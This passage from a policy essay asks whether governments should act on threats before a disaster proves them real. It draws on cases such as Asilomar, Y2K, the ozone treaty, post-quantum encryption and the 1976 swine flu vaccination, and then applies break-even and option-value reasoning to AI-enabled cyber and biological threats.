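HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The criticism is fair on authority and emergency money, which officials could at least have started to settle in the autumn. But no government could have built a mask industry in four months. That work would have had to start after earlier warnings. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that experts inside and outside government had warned of planning gaps for decades. HHS designed the exercise because of weaknesses it had noticed during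 the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

The funding problem then occurred much as the exercise had predicted. Congress took only two days to pass the first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, but it became law on 6 March 2020, 67 days after the agency first heard of the outbreak.

Crimson Contagion simulated a flu pandemic, but COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. A government that had responded to the exercise by buying only flu medicines would have had the wrong ones. Masks, available funding and a clear chain of command would have helped against either disease. The same distinction between specific and general preparations applies to AI-enabled threats, because nobody can be sure which attack will come first.

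### Why some disasters change policy

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises an explanation that the political scientist John Kingdon offered in 1984. Public problems, proposed solutions and political conditions usually develop separately. Officials may know about a problem for years without a workable solution, and experts may have a solution that no politician wants. When a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together, a *policy window* opens and a proposal can pass. The window usually closes when public attention moves on.

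A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda. It draws attention to the problem, but people still have to work out a solution. In 1937 Congress had already debated a bill for four years, so it could add the section on new drugs to a nearly finished text. Without that text, legislators would have had to start over as public interest faded. After the Texas freeze of 2011, investigators had identified the problem and NERC had drafted a solution, but the industry opposed it and the damage had not been severe enough to overcome that opposition.

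Thomas Birkland, who has studied disaster policy since the 1990s, made Kingdon's idea precise enough to test. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, mainly to one place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance which will change the agenda.

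COVID-19 fits this definition poorly because it spread over weeks, affected the whole world, and was known to officials before most of the public. It still dominated Congress's agenda, and Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief and treatment but did not change existing institutions to prevent another such crisis. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, almost three years after the outbreak began.

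The first major AI-enabled attack might not settle the argument. An attack that shut down a region's hospitals in a single morning would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. But an engineered epidemic would spread more like COVID-19, and investigators might take months to learn whether AI had played any part, if they ever did. The public could then demand travel bans and ignore synthesis screening.

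### Can governments act without a disaster?

The cases above cannot show that only disasters produce rules, because each begins with a disaster. A fair test would also count the rules that governments adopted in quieter times, which are harder to find. When a rule works, the harm it prevents doesn't happen, and few people remember why the rule exists. Thalidomide is an exception because Americans could see in Europe the harm that the 1938 act had prevented at home.

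Even among these cases, some rules came without a disaster. The first mandatory cold-weather standards for the power grid came from an inquiry into a cold spell that forced no power cuts. Britain's first asbestos rules followed a medical study, though they came 33 years after the first warning.

Reformers also cannot rely on a disaster to produce a rule. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities to change policy, and that change is more likely after repeated experience of the same failure. Texas, for example, had blackouts or near misses in 2011, 2014 and 2018 before any standard was binding. If a government waits for an AI-enabled disaster before acting,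 the first one may therefore lead only to a study and a voluntary guideline.

When reform does come, it may leave the country worse prepared for a different disaster. Birkland gives an example in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. The emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, so the attacks gave little reason to reorganise it. The department nevertheless took away FEMA's preparedness work and concentrated on terrorism, while planning for natural disasters declined. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal response was widely seen as a failure, and Congress gave FEMA its preparedness work back the following year. Birkland acknowledges that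 FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed a better agency too.

Some laws provide money for prevention only after a disaster. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* explains that under the main US disaster relief act of 1988, states received money to reduce future damage as a percentage of federal spending on repairs. A town at high risk of flooding therefore got nothing from this programme until a disaster had struck. Congress created a separate fund for work before disasters in 2000, but Birkland considers the sums too small to reduce the damage from moderate or large disasters.

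### What waiting bought

Waiting did bring some benefits, most clearly public consent. After the elixir deaths, the mother of a girl named Joan wrote to ask President Roosevelt to stop the sale of such drugs. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility, but the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. The Texas blackout made it easier for FERC to insist on a faster timetable over the industry's objections. But the vote against stricter rules in 2023 shows that an industry's consent can end in less than three years.

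A disaster can also reveal how a system fails, which is the strongest practical reason to delay a rule. In 2021 investigators found that 81% of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. A rule that only required owners to state their plants' limits would not have exposed this. The finding let the investigators recommend that owners identify and protect the components that fail in the cold.

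Much of what people learned, however, was available before the disasters. Medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few animal tests would have shown that the elixir was deadly. In Texas, emergency power cuts in 2021 shut down gas facilities that supplied power plants, worsening the shortage. Investigators had recommended a review of those facilities ten years earlier. The 2019 exercise had also revealed the gaps in funding and supplies without anyone dying.

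The harm from waiting for a disaster before making rules depends heavily on whether anyone can stop the disaster after the first cases. About six gallons of the elixir killed more than 100 people, and at that rate all 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000. Inspectors prevented this by tracing bottles through sales slips and prescriptions, and in one case by walking to a grave where a family had left the dead man's medicine. They could do so because the elixir was a physical product with a known maker and a limited supply. Nobody could collect every copy of an open-weight model after its first use in an attack, and a contagious virus would keep spreading while officials looked for its source.

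## When action came before a disaster, and when the alarm was false

Governments and companies have sometimes acted before the harm they feared happened. Biologists accepted limits on gene splicing in the 1970s, organisations repaired their computers before the year 2000, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments and companies are now replacing encryption that a future computer could break. Acting early can also go wrong. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing disease.

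### Gene splicing, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people with a cancer virus, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 other researchers found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, even though nobody had fallen ill.

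About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Researchers would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biology, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and banned a few kinds of experiment.

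Working rules came 23 months after the public warning, faster than with asbestos or CIRCIA. NIH needed no new law because it could withdraw grants from laboratories that ignored the guidelines. Few laboratories could do the work, their own scientists had raised the alarm, and no industry yet depended on the technique. However, the guidelines did not bind private companies, and the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. They were trying to prevent accidents among colleagues, which is easier than stopping people who want to do harm.

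The NIH rules burdened laboratories mainly by delaying experiments and requiring special facilities, though nobody measured the total burden. The danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared. When government researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the rules in 1979. In hindsight, the strictest rules look more like a response to a false alarm than the model of foresight that people often praise Asilomar for being. They seem to have done little harm because NIH could correct them.

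### The year-2000 repairs

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Specialists had warned about this since the 1970s, but most large organisations began repairs only in the mid-1990s. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The United States spent about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent roughly $8.5 billion.

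Staff searched programs for dates, fixed the errors and then ran the systems with the clock set forward. A sceptical manager could watch the payroll fail in a test. Nobody could postpone the deadline, and an organisation that missed it would suffer much of the damage itself. US regulators added some pressure by making listed companies disclose how ready they were, and a 1998 law limited companies' liability for information they shared in good faith about repairs.

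Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though some systems failed. A US military ground station could not process images from spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a laboratory computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women, so the health service wrongly told them they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Critics such as the economist John Quiggin argue that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent comparatively little, yet had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that all of them benefited from corrected software made elsewhere. Late starters could also copy methods that others had paid to develop.

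The first reply is weaker for the many American schools and small businesses that had done little and still had few problems. But the point about corrected software applies to them too, since they mostly used standard products that the manufacturers had already fixed. Comparing what countries spent cannot settle the dispute, because repairs in one country protected users in others. Tests had found real faults in banking and payroll systems, where a failure on the day would have been costly. But an office that could have waited for a minor program to fail and then fixed it probably overspent.

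### The ozone treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Their argument rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers had cheap alternatives for spray cans, but not yet for refrigerators.

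International action took longer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention to cooperate on ozone, but it did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the spring ozone layer above their Antarctic station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

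That makes the treaty only partly an example of acting before the damage. The public knew about the ozone hole, but scientists had not yet agreed on its cause. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions for that reason. It very likely still influenced the governments that sent them. The 1978 ban is a better example of early action, and it shows that governments can tackle the easiest part of a problem on theory alone.

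A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, accepted international limits in 1986. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades and that its benefits would be in the trillions. Producers and consumers paid most of the cost, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to help poorer ones move away from CFCs. Governments could tighten the treaty as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later moved the date up to 1996.

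CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a UN estimate that action under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures come from models of a world without the treaty, so they are much less certain than a count of patients.

### Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break

Banks, browsers and governments use RSA, a form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them quickly. No such machine exists. The largest number anyone has factored with Shor's method on a quantum computer is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site.

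It still makes sense to start now, because a spy can copy encrypted files today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. A secret that must last 20 years may already be exposed. The US standards agency, NIST, began a public search for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. These *post-quantum* methods run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

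In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Federal agencies must change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and change digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, by the end of 2031. Officials must also propose a rule within 180 days that would give contractors until the end of 2030. Forrester's *Use The New Executive Order As A Canary For Enterprise PQC Migration* notes that the earlier target for federal systems was 2035. Guidance for the remaining civilian systems still runs to that year, according to *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026*.

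In 2024 the White House estimated that the order would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years. It depends on Congress for the money. The order offers operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure help with planning but sets them no deadline.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number but at first gave very few details of his method, according to Scientific American. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips and that the job took ten days and about 30 chip-years of computing. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running at once.

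These records have not changed the official deadlines. The White House had already brought its dates forward in June, citing quantum computers. On 1 December, *Is RSA broken?* still listed NIST's planned dates of 2030 for discouraging the old methods and 2035 for forbidding them. Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, the usual size today, would be about 35 billion times harder than the September record, by the site's estimate. Older 1,024-bit keys are in more danger. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis thinks many organisations with large collections of graphics chips could break them. Anyone still using such keys should replace them now, whatever the deadline for quantum computers.

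AI research could cause more trouble for the post-quantum methods meant to replace today's encryption. In late November a false rumour spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Ferreira (2026) explains in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* that Anthropic's paper concerned theoretical attacks on post-quantum methods. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, quotes the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai, who expects no threat to today's encryption. But in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described how researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that was not yet in use. An agency will be safer if it builds systems that can switch methods than if it installs a single replacement with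 no easy way to change it.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the one who died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people.

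The experts had good reasons to worry. Blood tests indicated that the virus had passed from person to person among more than 200 recruits, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). People under 50 had no antibodies against it. In 1957 and 1968, new strains had caused pandemics before most people could get a vaccine, but this time there were months to prepare.

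Other evidence was reassuring. Only one recruit had died, and investigators found no swine flu in the towns around the base. Some experts expected a pandemic because they believed one came about every 11 years, but that idea was based on very few cases. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study the government later commissioned from Neustadt and Fineberg, lists overconfidence in theories built on meagre evidence among the main faults in the decision.

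Officials felt they had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. Without the roosters, they could not resume production for several months. When the government's vaccine advisers met in March, one member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, CDC director David Sencer and a few others rejected this idea during a break because distribution would take too long, and the full meeting never really discussed it.

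On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, then about 200 million people, and Congress approved about $135 million. Evidence then emerged that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. CDC reconsidered the programme but continued it.

Vaccination was due to begin in late summer but started only on 1 October. Trials showed that one dose did not work well in children, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries. Soon after vaccination began, three elderly people who had received injections at the same clinic died. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had killed them, but news of the deaths frightened the public. The programme still reached between 40 and 45 million people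 in ten weeks, about twice as many as any earlier flu campaign.

By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. Swine flu had not reappeared anywhere, so even a small risk from the vaccine was hard to justify. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

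Doctors then searched for cases nationwide. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who became ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of those 532 would have developed the disease anyway, so the study compared vaccinated and unvaccinated adults. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 in all. NEJM Clinician notes that studies of later flu vaccines found either no increase or about one extra case per million.

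More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner's figures suggest a total cost of around $225 million, including the lawsuits. The halt also delayed protection against the Victoria strain of flu, because the only vaccine against it was mixed with the suspended one. The Victoria strain broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977. After much debate, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined vaccine for people at high risk.

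Sencer and Millar defend the programme, arguing that governments should prefer doing too much to doing too little when lives are at stake, and that a pandemic could have cost far more than the vaccine. Sencer was not a neutral judge, since he had recommended the programme and lost his job after it failed, but the argument is reasonable. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what people knew in March.

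The government's mistake was to make several decisions at once. Officials had to decide early about production because of the roosters, but they could have waited until autumn to decide about injections. In the meantime, they could have sent vaccine to the states and agreed on what evidence would justify using it. This would have protected people more slowly if the flu had returned, and in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine reached people before large outbreaks began. But waiting would have let officials use the evidence from the summer.

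CDC had set up a system to watch for side effects, which detected the paralysis cases in time to stop the injections. The programme also left the country with a better system for tracking disease.

### How common are false alarms?

The European Environment Agency's 2001 study of early warnings, which covered the asbestos case, included no examples of false alarms. The agency had asked industry for some but judged none of them suitable. It tried to fill the gap in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner on 88 alleged false alarms.

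The researchers found these cases by searching publications and websites and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The researchers relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and then on individual studies.

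Only four of the 88 passed. The first was the swine flu programme. The second was a 1977 rule requiring warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The third was in 1971, when the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a severe crop disease to return, but the disease came back much more mildly. In the fourth, US regulators for years held back the use of irradiation to kill germs in food, though later reviews found the method safe for consumers.

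Of the rest, Hansen and Tickner classify 28 as real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer, which some critics still dismissed in the 1990s. In 32 cases the science was unsettled, and in 11 no government had acted. In seven, those alleging a false alarm ignored part of the danger, and six involved replacing one risk with another.

The count of four false alarms out of 88 depends heavily on the unsettled cases. It would rise to 36 if all of those proved harmless and governments had regulated them all. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study labelled some risks as real without showing that they had caused or could cause harm. In one case, it treated a deliberately cautious regulatory assumption as a measured value. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list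 so that others could check.

The definition also leaves out harm from mistaken warnings that governments resisted. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated, but the case does not count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

The agency also had an interest in the answer, since it promotes precaution and had already published a volume on the consequences of ignoring warnings. A critic writing for Cambridge Network calls it an organisation with a mission. But most of the 88 examples came from a few authors who were trying to show that regulators overreact. Their examples should have been among the strongest available, which makes it significant that so many turned out to be real risks or remained unresolved.

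The list still cannot show how often alarms are false, because it is a collection of disputed cases rather than a sample of all precautionary measures. It also omits Asilomar and the year-2000 repairs. The agency had considered the year-2000 problem as a possible case for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

### Conditions that made action easier

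The table compares the four early actions with the swine flu programme.

| | Gene splicing | Year 2000 | Ozone | Encryption | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed deadline** | No | Yes | No natural one; the treaty set dates | Official dates, but nobody knows when the threat will arrive | The next flu season, if the experts were right |
| **Who had to act** | A few laboratories and one main funder | Millions of organisations | A few producers and many governments | Many agencies and suppliers | A few vaccine makers, the states and the whole population |
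| **Ready substitute or remedy** | Partly: barriers existed, weakened bacteria needed work | Yes | For spray cans at first, later for cooling | Yes, since 2024 | A vaccine, after months of production |
| **Who paid** | Laboratories and funders | Owners of the computers | Producers, consumers and richer countries | Agencies and contractors | Taxpayers, and people harmed by the vaccine |
| **Visible evidence** | No illness | Failures in tests | None in 1974; the ozone hole from 1985 | No capable machine | One death and an outbreak on one base |
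| **Ability to stop** | Yes, NIH relaxed its rules | Yes, but money already spent was gone | Yes, governments could revise the treaty | Partly, if systems can swap methods | Yes, but nobody could undo an injection |

Early action did not require a death or a fixed deadline, but in every case people had something practical they could do, even if it dealt with only part of the problem at first. Having a practical option helps explain why governments acted, but it does not show that they were right to. The swine flu programme also had a remedy, few producers and public money, which made it easier to go too far.

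We chose these five cases because they are well known, so they cannot prove which conditions matter most. They leave out warnings that governments ignored without any harm, and precautions so routine that nobody wrote about them. We also cannot observe what would have happened without the ozone treaty of the 1980s, so the harm that early action prevented is always an estimate. But the cases disprove the claim that governments can act only after a disaster.

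AI-enabled cyberattacks meet several of the conditions. Defenders can see the threat in tests, just as companies saw their payroll systems fail in tests before 2000. Ordinary software updates can fix many of the flaws that AI finds. A few companies build the most capable models, so an agreement among them could allow time for precautions, as the scientists' pause did in 1974.

The incentives to prepare for AI-enabled threats are worse than they were for the year-2000 problem, though. A company that ignored that problem risked its own payroll, but a hospital that neglects security also endangers its patients, much as Texas power plants left households to endure blackouts. Defenders also have an uncertain amount of time to prepare, rather than a fixed deadline. And ransomware gangs, unlike date fields or CFCs, can change their methods after defenders fix a flaw, so software security work can't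 be finished the way the repairs of 1999 could.

Engineered disease meets fewer of the conditions. The evidence comes mainly from tests of models' knowledge, and nobody can prepare a specific vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't yet exist. DNA suppliers can screen orders now, but they pay for the checks while the benefits go mostly to other people. Some measures are also easier to reverse than others. If the threat fades, a government can drop a screening rule or leave masks in a warehouse, but it cannot take back a vaccine people have received. A company cannot take back an open-weight model either, so a pause before release, like the one Berg asked for in 1974, is much easier to correct than a mistaken release.

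## Deciding whether to act before there is proof

In March 1976 American officials had to decide how to respond to swine flu before they knew whether it would become another 1918 pandemic or disappear. Officials preparing for AI-enabled attacks face the same evidence dilemma. An early measure may not work, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable", as Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report*.

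David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched. Bengio and colleagues worry about the same thing happening to a bad policy. Collingridge's concern fits decisions about AI models themselves, such as whether to release one openly. It fits hardening less well, because a hospital can install offline backups for about the same price after AI has spread as before. But the hospital goes without that protection while it waits. A ministry can compare that loss with the cost of acting if it is willing to roughly estimate both.

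### A break-even probability

Suppose a defence would cost a government *C* a year. Without it, a major incident has a probability *p* of happening in any year and would do damage *D*, counted in money and including a value for lives lost. The average yearly damage is then *p·D*. The defence averts a share *r* of this, either by making the incident less likely or by making it less harmful. It also brings side benefits worth *b* a year whether or not the incident happens, such as fewer losses to ordinary criminals. The defence is worth its cost if

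*p·r·D + b > C*

Few people can say what *p* is, so it is more useful to work out how high it would have to be. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even probability:

*p = (C − b) / (r·D)*

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year, brings $2 billion a year in side benefits, and would prevent 20% of the damage from a $10 trillion incident. Its net cost is $8 billion a year, and it would save $2 trillion if the incident happened. It therefore breaks even if the chance of the incident is 0.4% a year ($8 billion divided by $2 trillion), or one in 250. A government that thinks the incident is more likely than that should fund the programme.

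The table shows the break-even probability for other values of *r* and *D*, with the same cost and side benefits.

| Share of damage averted | Damage of $100bn | Damage of $1tn | Damage of $10tn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **5%** | Never worthwhile | 16% | 1.6% |
| **20%** | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| **50%** | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |

An incident costing $100 billion would be about the size of the 2021 Texas blackout, and one costing $10 trillion would be closer to a pandemic. The same programme can be worth its cost against the larger incident but not the smaller one. Its effectiveness, *r*, matters just as much, since halving *r* doubles the break-even probability. People argue far more about the likelihood of an attack than about *r*, although the evidence on both is thin.

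Side benefits can also determine whether the programme is worthwhile. If they rose from $2 billion to $9 billion a year, the break-even probability would fall from 0.4% to 0.05%. If they reached $10 billion, the programme would be a *no-regret measure*, meaning a defence that is worth its cost even if the AI-enabled threat never arrives.

The formula is easy to misuse. The probability has to cover every incident the defence would help with, so for a stock of masks it includes natural epidemics as well as engineered ones. The share averted has to allow for the chance that the defence arrives late or fails. The formula also treats a 0.4% chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $40 billion. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid such a large disaster, so the formula somewhat understates the case for guarding against the worst incidents.

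### What waiting is worth

Besides acting now or never, a government can usually wait a year. Waiting lets it keep its money and learn more, but leaves it without the defence for longer.

Suppose a defence costs $100 billion to build, lasts 20 years and has no resale value. Officials think there is an even chance that the threat is real. If it is, an incident has a 1% probability each year, and the defence saves $2 trillion per incident, or $20 billion a year on average. For simplicity, this example leaves out interest and side benefits.

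Waiting for proof can be better than building today, even when building is worth the money and an incident might happen during the wait. Building today costs $100 billion and has an average benefit of $200 billion, because there is an even chance that the threat is real and protection is worth $20 billion a year for 20 years. But suppose tests of AI models will show within a year whether the threat is real. If officials wait for the result, they have an even chance of saving the whole $100 billion, which is worth $50 billion on average. If the threat turns out to be real, they lose a year of protection worth $20 billion, which reduces the average gain from waiting by $10 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $40 billion on average.

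That advantage disappears if the information comes slowly or the danger is greater. Each year of delay costs another $10 billion on average, so building today would be better if the tests took more than five years. If a real threat had a yearly probability of 6%, waiting even one year would save $50 billion but lose $60 billion of protection.

If the defence takes two years to build, a decision today brings no protection until it is finished, so officials need the probability for two years from now. That may be higher than today's if AI models keep improving. New information is useful only if it arrives with enough time left to build the defence, which the slack formula measures. A government that waits for a major incident as proof will then spend two more years without the defence.

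The government has a cheaper option than building everything now. It could spend, say, $5 billion on designs, draft rules and reserved factory time that would shorten construction by a year. If the threat proves real, the country gets an extra year of protection, worth $20 billion. The chance of that is even, so the preparation is worth $10 billion on average, twice its cost. If the threat proves false, the government has lost $5 billion instead of $100 billion.

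### Irreversible choices

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an analysis of the value of waiting before developing wild land, and Claude Henry published another. A country that leaves a valley alone can still build there later, but if it builds and then discovers that people valued the valley as it was, it cannot restore the wilderness. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

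A similar argument applies to business investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the two cases. If a company cannot recover the money it spends on a factory, and will know more about demand next year, it may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable today.

For AI-enabled threats, these arguments can point in opposite directions. Releasing an open-weight model can't be undone, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold it back. Money spent on a specialised vaccine plant is hard to recover, so the same prospect is a reason to delay building it. But an epidemic during the delay would cause deaths, which are also irreversible. The OECD notes that both lost benefits and money spent can be irreversible, and gives the example of equipment that serves only one purpose. In a 2003 review of the economics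 of precaution, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich concluded that the prospect of better information does not always justify stronger measures today. Whether it does depends partly on people's attitudes to risk.

Arrow and Fisher's original argument also assumes that information will arrive with time, whatever is decided about the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is reasonable for what AI models can do, because companies and government institutes will keep testing them whether or not any hospital buys backups. But it is a poor assumption about whether the backups work, so a ministry that only waits will learn more about *p* and very little about *r*, which affects the answer just as much. The ministry could learn about *r* without committing to the full cost by installing backups in ten hospitals and rehearsing a recovery.

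### What economists have estimated

The most detailed estimate of the return on acting early concerns vaccines. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) proposes spending $60 billion on factories and supplies before the next pandemic, and $5 billion a year on upkeep, so that the world could produce enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months. During COVID-19, that took about two years from the detection of the virus, and most of the delay came from expanding production, not from discovering or approving the vaccines.

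Glennerster and colleagues estimated the likelihood of a pandemic from records of epidemics since 1600, adjusted for how often epidemics have occurred in the past 20 years. They put the yearly probability of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1%. Their damage estimate adds up deaths, lost output and lost schooling. They valued each death at $1.3 million, their figure for the value of a *statistical life*, which is the amount a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. On these assumptions, the expected cost of pandemics to the world averages $712 billion a year.

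They then compared the proposal with waiting until a pandemic begins, when governments would build as much capacity as they can, starting before regulators have approved a vaccine. Building in advance still completes the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner and is worth $504 billion more after costs. This figure covers only the next serious pandemic. Some of the early spending replaces emergency spending, which falls from $53 billion to $22 billion.

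Several of the model's inputs are judgments, such as the assumptions that vaccines can prevent half of the remaining harm and that owners recover 70% of the cost of spare capacity by renting it out between pandemics. When Glennerster and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, the gain never fell below $288 billion. Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were 20 times less likely, with one as bad as COVID-19 expected once in 2,100 years instead of once in 105. However, several assumptions could be wrong at once, and reserve factories can fail. One American company with a reserve contract had contamination problems during COVID-19. Even so, the wide margin for error in the pandemic probability makes the conclusion about as firm as this kind of analysis allows.

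The estimate covers natural pandemics, so it supports building vaccine capacity without relying on any forecast about AI. Building only half the capacity would also be worthwhile. It would cost $30 billion up front and bring a gain of $303 billion, so the first half of the money does more good than the second.

No comparable record exists for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers the chance that AI kills everyone, through misuse or through a system that people cannot control. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

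How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. Jones then ran the model ten million times with random values for the main assumptions. On average, the best share was 8.1% of output, or nearly $7,000 per American each year.

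The results vary widely around the average. In 33% of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it. If spending is five times less effective, the best amount in the central case falls from 15.8% to zero. Nobody has measured that effectiveness, so Jones had to choose a range for it. The model therefore gives a good reason to find out which measures work, but it cannot show that any particular defence is worth the money. It also leaves out the option of waiting for information. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Jones cites, found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the damage it causes is irreversible.

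### Why one threat at a time gives the wrong answer

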